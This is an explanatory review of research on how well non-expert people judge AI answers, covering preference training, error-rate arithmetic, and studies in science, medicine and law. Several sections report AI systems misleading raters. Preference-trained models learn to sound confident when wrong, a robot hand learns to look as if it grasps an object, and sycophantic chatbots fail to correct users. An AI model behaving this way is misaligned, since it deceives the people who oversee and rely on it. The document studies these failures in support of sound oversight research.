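# How accurately people judge AI answers beyond their own expertise

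## What raters of AI answers do and how their accuracy is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in almost every field, and their developers depend on people to judge those answers. A rater is a person who decides whether an AI answer is correct, or which of two answers is better. Many raters judge answers outside their training. A history teacher may have to check a claim about kidney function, or a programmer may have to pick the better of two legal summaries. Such raters are non-experts, even if they are skilled in other fields. Their accuracy matters because developers and the public rely on their verdicts for three different purposes.

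### What people use the ratings for

People rate AI answers partly to train models. In preference training, usually known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that people score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits the technique with the success of ChatGPT's release and describes it as one of three methods that developers now apply after a model has learned to predict text. The other two are instruction tuning, which teaches the model to respond to requests, and the newest method, which rewards the model for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Human preferences matter most for questions that no program can check, where it is also hardest to check the raters.

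Ratings are also used to rank models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user types a question, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that companies use such votes to evaluate, train and advertise their products, although the voters are often anonymous and untrained, and often take about a minute to vote.

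The last use of ratings is to support claims about safety. In September 2026 Anthropic, Claude's developer, assessed whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Specialists worked through scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded, partly on this evidence, that the model did not cross the threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with the conclusion but objected that it relied too heavily on subjective judgments from perhaps fewer than ten experts.

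A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers adopt the practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. If the evidence includes human approval, the argument has to account for how often people approve things that are wrong.

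### Four tasks that look alike

Answering a question means producing an answer, while verifying means deciding whether an existing answer is correct. Verifying can be easier, as with Sudoku. Solving a puzzle can take an hour of trial and error, but checking a finished grid takes a couple of minutes. The checker only has to confirm that the printed clues are still in place and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. This check settles whether the solution is correct, and it requires no talent for Sudoku.

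Some answers take about as much work to check as to produce. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where the checker has to redo the addition column by column. A rater in a hurry might check only the last ten digits and so approve a total that is wrong further to the left.

Much professional work is more like the long sum than the Sudoku. Wei points out that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research with AI agents, similarly argues that a reviewer of a 200-line script must reconstruct the author's logic before judging it, while someone who writes the script comes to understand the logic along the way. Preparation can make checking faster. Anyone who has the correct answer to a competition mathematics problem can check another person's answer at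 a glance, but raters of AI answers usually have no such reference.

Choosing between two answers requires less knowledge than verifying either. A rater can prefer one legal memo to another without knowing whether it is sound, even when both are wrong. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared choosing with scoring by having a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers chose between pairs of answers, and lawyers from the same pool scored single answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The ranking from the choices matched the intended order closely, with a mean rank correlation of 0.91 (1 is a perfect match, 0 no relation). The correlation for rubric scores was only 0.15, and scoring took more than twice as long. Because the intended order came from the instructions to the model, the experiment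 tests whether lawyers notice differences that the researchers built in, which may not be the differences a client would care about most.

Finding the flaw in an argument is harder than giving a verdict, because a rater can reject a wrong answer by luck or for a bad reason. Checking a flaw that somebody else has pointed out is much easier than finding it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, explains in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are poor at finding all the bugs in a large body of code, but can judge far more easily whether a bug that another model has flagged is real. Having people check flagged flaws is one of the ideas behind scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided. However, a rater who confirms one bug still does not know whether there are others.

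### Scoring a rater against an answer key

Researchers score raters against an answer key, the set of answers they treat as correct. Wen and colleagues used panels of three to five readers with no time limit for questions about long passages, and an average of 34 automatic tests per problem for programs. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used labels from high-quality human raters for 1,918 sentences from AI responses. Such keys can contain errors, which matters most on specialist questions.

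Each judgment then falls into one of four cells. Suppose a rater verifies 100 answers, of which the key marks 60 as correct:

| | Key: correct | Key: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater says correct | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Rater says wrong | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If a rater judges 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and approves 54 of the correct answers and 24 of the wrong ones, three rates describe the result. The approval rate is the share of all answers that the rater calls correct, whether or not they are, which is 78%. The error rate is the share of all judgments that disagree with the answer key. The rater approved 24 wrong answers and rejected 6 correct ones, so it is 30%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater calls correct, which is 24 of 40, or 60%. A rater can therefore agree with the key 70% of the time and still approve most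 of the wrong answers.

The error rate also depends on how good the model is. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct, *m* the share of correct answers that the rater rejects, and *f* the false positive rate. Then

error rate = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

In the table, this gives an error rate of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the same rater, with the same habits, judges a better model that is right 90 times in 100, the error rate drops to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. The rater has not improved and still approves six wrong answers in ten. Someone who approved everything without reading it would have an error rate of only 10%. The false positive rate is more useful to anyone worried about wrong answers being approved, though with a very good model it is based on few cases. When Wen and colleagues compared raters' false positive rates on two models, they used only questions that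 both models had got wrong, so that neither model had the easier set.

Small scoring decisions also affect measured accuracy. Jain and colleagues let raters label a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed" and counted both as "inaccurate". They counted "can't confidently assess" as an error, so admitting doubt lowered a rater's accuracy as much as giving a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues asked raters for their confidence in steps of 25 percentage points and counted anything above 50% as approval.

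Accuracy also has to be compared with what guessing would achieve. A guesser is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four, so 60% correct is weak on a two-option test but respectable on a four-option one. Subtracting the chance level from each score, then dividing by the difference between a perfect score and chance, puts both on one scale: (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 is 0.20, and (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 is about 0.47. The chance level depends on how many verdicts the rater can give. A person who verifies one proposed answer to a four-option question can say only "correct" or "wrong", so a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Wen and colleagues cut four-option questions down to two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, which raised the chance level for anyone choosing between them. Guessers can also beat chance by luck, especially on short tests.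 On 20 two-option questions, about one guesser in four will get 12 or more right.

Accuracy can be measured for individual raters or for a group. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, raters working without AI help were right 75.1% of the time on average, while the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The gap was wider in Yang and colleagues' study, where a single choice between two answers agreed with the intended order only 67% of the time, compared with 54% for rubric scores, but the pooled choices recovered that order almost perfectly. Pooling cancels mistakes that raters make independently, but if most raters make the same mistake, a larger panel will be wrong more consistently.

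Calculating any of these rates requires an answer key. Nobody had one for the scores of 0 to 4 in Anthropic's weapons assessment, and counting can't settle which of the three chemists was right. Researchers mostly test raters on questions with known answers, then infer how the same people would do on questions without known answers. That inference can be wrong, particularly if the questions with known answers are easier.

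### How ratings become model behaviour

Preference training also runs without an answer key. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Lambert describe much the same procedure:

1. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions and have it write two or more answers to each of many questions.
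2. Raters say which answer they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It gives every answer a score.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty can keep it from drifting too far from its starting point.

In a common version of step 3, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

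P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The reward model replaces people in step 4 because asking a person about every new answer would cost too much. Developers often repeat the whole cycle with new ratings.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three things that this procedure tends to conflate: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time calls it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly raises the reward model's score. It improves correctness only to the extent that raters could recognise correct answers. If raters tend to prefer a confident tone, the reward model learns to give confident answers higher scores, and the trained model will sound confident whether or not it is right. In their experiments, Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training made raters less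 accurate.

### Why raters get it wrong

Some raters lack the knowledge or skill to catch errors in AI answers. In Anthropic's assessment, the model's errors included dose figures that proved to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while users who did not know how carried them forward. Extra time may not solve this problem. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, a task that takes skill more than specialist knowledge.

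Other raters have too little time. Employers often pay raters per example, which rewards cutting corners. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of several thousand words. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through only 750 words in that time, so raters had to search the passage well to find the parts they needed.

A rater may also have too little information to judge well, which neither expertise nor patience can fix. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using ratings from people who judged its attempts from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on screen that looked the same as reaching for it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that preference training on partial views can favour a model that makes its work look better than it is.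 The proof assumes that raters calculate expected values, which real people do not do, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

Casper and colleagues think better methods could ease shortages of time and information, but they regard tasks too hard for people to judge as a basic limit of preference training. They call this division soft, and the causes do overlap. A rater who runs out of time before page nine lacks the same information as one who never received that page, and a non-expert with a free afternoon can look up much of what a specialist already knows. If an experiment gives non-experts three minutes per question, researchers therefore can't tell whether errors come from lack of knowledge or lack of time, and the error rate is a poor guide to how the same people would do with an hour.

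## Tests of non-experts on questions beyond their training

Researchers can give non-experts plenty of time to see whether they fail for lack of knowledge or lack of time, as they did with GPQA. This set of 448 four-option questions covers biology, physics and chemistry, and specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent over 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right. Specialists who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect.

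Random guessing would score 25%. On the scale from the previous section, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score, the non-experts scored 0.12 and the specialists 0.53. That gap is too large for haste to be a good explanation.

Developers often test models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two specialists answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the benchmark came out, scored 39% on it. Non-experts scored lower than that on the full set, which includes the questions they found easier. *Sanity Checks* notes that later models have improved substantially. A non-expert who checks a current model's answers to such questions is therefore likely to be worse at answering them than the model.

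### From answering questions to judging answers

The people who took GPQA answered questions. None of them judged an AI answer, so their scores bear on the accuracy of raters only by inference. A rough model shows how far the inference goes. Suppose a non-expert either knows the answer or guesses. To score 34%, the person must know about 12% of the answers and guess the rest, because 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34. If a chatbot now gives this person a wrong answer, the person will reject it in the 12% of cases where they know the right one. In the other 88% they will approve it with some probability *a*, which stands for how far they trust an answer they can't check:

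false positive rate = 0.88 × *a*

A non-expert who tosses a coin when unsure would approve 44% of wrong answers. One who always trusts the chatbot would approve 88%, and one who accepts only a tenth of doubtful answers would approve 9% of wrong ones. For a specialist who scores 65%, the share is 0.47 × *a*, where *a* is the fraction of doubtful answers they accept. A rater's knowledge limits the share of wrong answers they could approve, but the actual share also depends on how much they trust the chatbot, which GPQA does not measure.

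The model also leaves out the explanation that usually comes with an AI answer. An explanation can help a rater, who may be able to look up one of its steps and find it false, but it can also lead a rater to abandon a correct belief. Only tests in which people judge answers can show which effect is larger.

### Easy questions were not safe either

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, ran such a test on models from 2020 to 2023, which are now old. They collected about 4.2 million answers from 32 models in three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project. They wanted to know whether people could rely on the models, or at least catch their mistakes, on any kind of question, perhaps a very easy kind.

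They recruited people online, mostly non-experts, for two surveys. In the first, which the paper calls S1, people estimated how likely a person was to fail at various questions. The researchers used these estimates to put every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, where 70 means that people expect 70% of people to fail. In the second survey, S2, participants read a model's answer and marked it as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said that they were unsure. The questions came from five types of task:

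| Task | Example | Expected human failure |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24,427 + 7,120 | 35% |
| Anagrams | Make a word from "ngiotuq" | 50% |
| Reworking information | Shorten each keynote in a conference agenda by 15 minutes | 55% |
| Science | Find the speed of light in a moving piece of glass | 72% |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 27 km of Toronto | 92% |

The tasks differ in how easily a person can check an answer, and the answer to a hard question can be easy to check. People expected 97% of others to fail at unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone who sees the answer "acknowledgements" can confirm it by crossing off letters. Checking an answer about Toronto requires a map and a table of populations.

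Zhou and colleagues looked for a range of difficulty in which participants rarely marked a wrong answer as correct. They found one for easy additions and a wider one for anagrams, the two tasks where answers are generally easy to check. They found no such range for geography, science or reworking information, even among the easiest questions. Participants could tell which questions were difficult, and the models made more errors on those, but participants did not reject answers to them more often. The technology news site Futurism put the share of wrong verdicts at between 10% and 40%, without separating wrong answers marked correct from correct answers marked wrong.

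Raters' mistakes would not matter on easy questions if the models always answered those correctly, but in most subjects they did not. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct on even the easiest questions. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. On hard questions, a model could avoid misleading raters by declining to answer. The earliest models often produced text that was not an answer at all, which a rater could hardly mistake for one. Models that developers had trained further, including with human feedback, replaced much of this text with plausible wrong answers, and GPT-4 almost never avoided answering. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots* quotes José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, describing the result as "more correct, but also more incorrect".

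The findings about models are out of date. Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use external tools or elaborate reasoning techniques, as leading models now do, so their results don't show that a current model would get 3,913 + 92 wrong. The findings about people are probably less dated, though they depend on the errors that people had to catch. If better models make fewer basic errors, the errors that remain may be harder to notice.

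There is evidence that newer models still give wrong answers confidently, at least when a user pushes them to commit. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel, in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer chatbots 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10 on each. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 4 cases, Perplexity in 9 and Meta AI in 19. All three did well on long-settled doctrine such as offer and acceptance. On ten scenarios about specific performance, a remedy that Parliament reformed in 2018, ChatGPT got 70% right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. The prompt told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and demanded a definite verdict, so some of the confidence came from the instructions, but a user who asks for a straight answer creates much the same conditions.

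### Medical answers

Medicine allows more direct tests, because researchers can ask physicians which answers are right and compare lay people's judgments with theirs. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each answer. The researchers then drew 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 that doctors had written on the site. They showed each of 96 lay people ten question-and-answer pairs without naming the source. The participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, along with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

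An answer could be classed as low-accuracy without any physician calling it wrong. Physicians rated accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and one "yes" and three "maybes" put an answer in the low-accuracy group. If every answer in that group is counted as wrong, the false positive rate is 87%, close to the 100% of someone who approves everything. The physicians who set the answer key may also have rated the AI answers too harshly. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers too, knowing the source of each answer, and scored the AI answers as significantly less accurate. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference.

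Some of the low-accuracy answers were therefore probably acceptable. Even if half of them were, and participants approved those at the same 95% rate as the high-accuracy answers, participants would still have approved 79% of the other half. Their approval had little to do with the physicians' assessments.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, got a very different number. They asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, to rate 15 short chatbot conversations about five common health problems. Ten conversations contained accurate advice and five inaccurate advice. Participants said on a seven-point scale whether they thought the advice was accurate. For the inaccurate advice, the answers were:

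| Health problem | Accurate | Neutral | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 36% | 23% | 42% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Rash | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Child with high fever | 17% | 11% | 71% |
| Heartburn | 11% | 12% | 77% |

Overall, participants called 75% of the accurate advice and 23% of the inaccurate advice accurate. They told the two apart far better than Shekar and colleagues' participants did. If neutral answers count as failures to catch an error, participants missed 42% of the inaccurate advice.

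Several differences between the studies may explain the gap between 87% and 23%. Shekar and colleagues offered only yes or no, which pushes undecided readers to pick a side, while Denecke and Gabarron included a middle option. GPT-3's errors came from attempts to answer patients' questions, whereas Denecke and Gabarron told an AI tool to write inaccurate advice, some of which was blunt. Few people believed the heartburn chatbot, which told the user to ignore the symptom because heartburn is never dangerous. More than a third of participants accepted the headache chatbot's more sensible-sounding advice, which attributed the headache to eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water.

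In Denecke and Gabarron's study, participants accepted the bad advice on chest pain more than twice as often as the bad advice on heartburn. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' suggestion that people catch false reassurance more easily when a condition is widely known to be dangerous, such as chest pain, than they do for rashes and heartburn. How plausible the wrong answer sounds seems to predict acceptance better, but five examples are too few to be sure. The researchers also judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without asking a clinician, and all participants saw the conversations in the same order.

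More recent models make so few errors that this kind of test is difficult. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 answer 30 medical questions from Reddit. Five physicians and ten lay people then rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings, but they saw clear differences in quality and ranked ChatGPT first for accuracy and completeness. The lay raters scored all three models about equally well. They rated trustworthiness, clarity and usefulness but were not asked about accuracy, so the study shows only that lay impressions did not match the physicians' ranking. Lay raters found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete.

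Raters who agree on which answer is better may still disagree about which answers contain errors. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared advice on medicines from physicians and from ChatGPT. Three evaluators, whom the study labels beginner, advanced and expert, each read 70 pairs of answers and preferred the physician's answer in 69, 68 and 70 cases respectively. But the beginner saw factual errors in 32 of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the evaluators scored 0.94 for preferences and 0.49 for errors. Preferences alone would not have revealed the disagreement about errors. With one evaluator at each level, the study can't show that experience explains the differences.

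People without relevant training can also miss faults that are not factual errors. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to distressed people who had posted on Reddit. They focused on replies that endorse the user's view of events, for instance by agreeing that a partner is to blame. Such replies can feel supportive but entrench a grievance. Where two clinically trained raters both found endorsement, the majority vote of lay raters found it in only 60% of cases. The lay raters did reasonably well on replies without endorsement, wrongly flagging 14% of them (a specificity of 86%).

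Pooling cancels independent mistakes, so a 40% miss rate in a majority vote suggests that most lay raters overlooked the same replies. Chi and colleagues also gave two other AI models a detailed list of behaviours to look for, and these models agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters. Lay people found friend-like and therapist-like replies about equally helpful, although the friend-like replies endorsed more than GPT-5.6 did by default and the therapist-like replies endorsed less.

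### Legal advice

There is less evidence from law, and much of it concerns willingness to act on advice more than judgments of whether the advice is right. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave people in the United Kingdom advice on traffic, planning and property law from either a lawyer or a language model. In one case, a neighbour was about to knock down a house without planning permission. When participants did not know the source, they were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyer's. A second experiment found the same result.

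In a third experiment, 110 people were asked to identify the source of the advice and did better than chance. This makes it less likely that participants simply could not tell the two kinds of advice apart. The model's advice had something recognisable about it, and people who did not know its source liked it. Their preference was a mistake only if the model's advice was worse, and their willingness to act on it can't show whether it was.

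Legal specialists worry that lay people would miss serious errors in AI answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, a 2025 study, tested AI models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee found that the best rulings the models drafted, notably GPT-4.1's, looked at first glance like authentic judicial documents but contained "cardinal errors" of legal logic and procedure. Across all models, factual correctness averaged 72%, but the accuracy of legal reasoning was below 40%. The committee feared that inexperienced lawyers could be misled by such texts. GPQA gives some reason to take this prediction seriously, but testing those readers directly would provide better evidence.

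John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students in India about how often they verify the citations that chatbots give them. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own habit of checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who had never come across one. John and colleagues think that students learn to check after a bad experience. The reverse is just as possible, because students who never check citations will rarely discover that one is fabricated. Checking that a judgment exists is also easier than checking that it applies. A real judgment may not support the argument, or a later statute may have superseded it, as happened in the chatbots' answers on specific performance.

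### Whether raters find the real flaw

Nearly all of these studies record only a verdict or a rating, so a rater who rejects a faulty answer for a bad reason is still scored as correct. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research on scalable oversight has the same weakness. It argues that a method that leads people to correct verdicts is less likely to work on new problems if nobody knows whether those people found the actual error.

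FindTheFlaws is a group of five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on logic. Each dataset contains questions with long worked solutions. Specialists have either confirmed that a solution is correct or marked the errors in it, which lets researchers check whether a non-expert has judged it correctly. For some of the flawed solutions, researchers asked models to introduce a mistake, and specialists then reviewed the result and sometimes rewrote it.

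With these annotations, researchers can ask a rater to say what is wrong and compare the reply with what the specialist marked. This makes lucky guesses much rarer. Suppose one step in a ten-step solution is wrong. A rater who tosses a coin will reject the solution half the time. If the rater must also name the faulty step and guesses, the chance of getting both right is 5% (0.5 × 0.1). The gap between how often raters reject flawed solutions and how often they name the flaw shows how much of their apparent accuracy comes from luck or general suspicion.

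Researchers can use the same annotations to test how well AI models critique answers, or to check whether a model arguing against a wrong answer has found the real flaw or only a persuasive objection. Earlier collections were less suited to hard questions. PRM800K contains 800,000 human labels on individual reasoning steps, but all of them concern mathematics, where a wrong step is relatively unambiguous. FELM covers several fields, but two-thirds of its prompts are school mathematics, requests for recommendations or writing, or general questions that need little specialist knowledge.

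FindTheFlaws suits a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better at a task than the unaided rater but worse than a specialist. The specialist supplies the answer key, and researchers measure how close the rater can get to it. In 2025, specialists still outperformed the best models on some of the datasets, and Recchia and colleagues consider those the most useful for experiments. As models catch up with specialists, researchers will be able to run such tests on fewer subjects. The datasets concentrate on errors serious enough to produce a wrong final answer, so they are less useful for testing whether non-experts notice bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

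## Experiments on length, confidence and fluency

In Denecke and Gabarron's study, bad medical advice fooled more people when it sounded sensible, but the sensible and the blunt examples also concerned different health problems. To isolate the effect of presentation, researchers show participants the same answer with either a long or a short explanation, or in either confident or hesitant words. If they assign the versions at random, any consistent difference in participants' judgments comes from the presentation. Few experiments keep the answer exactly the same, because rewriting it tends to change some of its claims.

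### Longer explanations

Early evidence on length came from Kabir and colleagues, who in 2023 compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with answers that people had written. More than half of ChatGPT's answers contained misleading information, according to Workplace Insight (2024), and they were considerably wordier than the human ones. Participants still preferred ChatGPT's answer 39% of the time. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports that Kabir and colleagues attributed this to ChatGPT's verbose, chatty style. But participants did not prefer ChatGPT's answer in most cases, and the two sets of answers also differed in tone and correctness, so the 39% figure doesn't show how much length contributed.

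*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled test with 301 people in the United States. Each participant read 40 AI answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all old models now. The questions were either multiple-choice, from ten academic subjects, or trivia.

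In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well each person told correct answers from wrong ones by calculating how often the person gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. Participants averaged about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the explanations.

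*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported a similar result from an experiment in which participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers before learning which were right. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a gap of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random correct answer would outscore a random wrong one about 55% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, with another 179 people, varied length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave no reasons at all, only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, in about nine words. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident in short explanations than in bare answers. The evidence for the first difference was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25,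 meaning that the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it did not. For the second difference, the factor was above 100. (A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.)

The longer explanations did not help participants spot wrong answers. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favours no difference. They probably knew too little to use the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the same one as the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

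Steyvers and colleagues also conclude that people overestimate how accurate models are, but their choice of questions weakens that finding. They picked questions so that the model's internal confidence ranged evenly from low to high, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. People used to a chatbot that is usually correct would overestimate it on such a set even if they read every explanation perfectly. The choice of questions doesn't affect the finding about length, because all versions of an explanation appeared with the same questions.

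In other experiments, explanations affected confidence more than accuracy, though not always. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The sample was small, and predicting a model's answer is a different task from judging whether the answer is right. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people given retrieved evidence or an AI explanation were confident even in their wrong judgments, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People without such help had low confidence throughout.

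Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, is the exception. In this preregistered study, 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions, saw advice and could then revise their answers. Neither adding a written justification nor the advice being correct significantly changed how much weight students gave it. Zhang measured how far students moved towards the advice, while Steyvers and colleagues measured stated confidence, so an explanation may make people feel surer without changing what they do.

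### Confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the model sounded. Each explanation opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by the same answer. Participants' confidence rose at each step for all three models, with Bayes factors above 100.

Hosking and colleagues had already tested whether confident wording hides errors. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer in a particular style, such as authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked a subset of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. With refusals left out, the results were:

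| Style | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught about 57% of the errors in hesitant answers (7.1 / 12.5), 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, which gave them little reason to do so.

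These rates are rough. Hosking and colleagues set the answer key themselves and say it is not strictly unbiased. If they divided the 300 answers evenly among the five styles they tested, each rate in the right-hand column comes from about 60 answers, and the 12.5% from fewer than ten errors. The styles also changed the content of the answers, as hesitant ones tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The difference in error rates is therefore not purely an effect of tone. But a difference in content alone would not easily explain why the crowdworkers' marks ran in the opposite direction to the researchers'.

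Complicated language had no such effect. When Hosking and colleagues told the models to use long words and technical terms, crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.4% of answers, close to the 5.1% they found in answers written as if for a child. The raters seem to have been influenced more by how confident the model sounded than by how educated.

First impressions may explain part of this. To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues showed some of them an answer to a different question. Raters correctly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as containing more factual errors, although its facts had not changed. Raters may find more errors in answers they dislike because they expect them, and may not look for errors in answers that impress them.

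A model can also sound convincing by agreeing with the user. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake to one that corrected it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested novices' beliefs before and after they solved problems with a chatbot that was either high or low in sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user). The less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. The more sycophantic chatbot did harm partly by failing to correct people, and a rater who sees only a pleasant conversation has no way to notice the missing corrections.

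In an experiment with 606 people, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, found that neither expressions of uncertainty nor human-like wording significantly changed how much people trusted a chatbot. Trusting a chatbot is broader than believing one of its answers, so people may think an answer that expresses doubt is less likely to be right without trusting the chatbot less.

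### Fluent and friendly chatbots

In *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested whether people who had passed a quiz on a subject would still be misled by a fluent but mistaken chatbot. Participants rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information, according to Radboud's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

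This comparison shows that good style can make up for errors in people's ratings, but it doesn't show that people missed the errors. Suppose participants deduct two points for a factual error and add two for pleasant prose. The fluent, wrong chatbot and the curt, correct one would then get equal ratings even if participants noticed every error. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to compare a fluent and a curt version of the same wrong answer and ask specifically whether the answer is correct.

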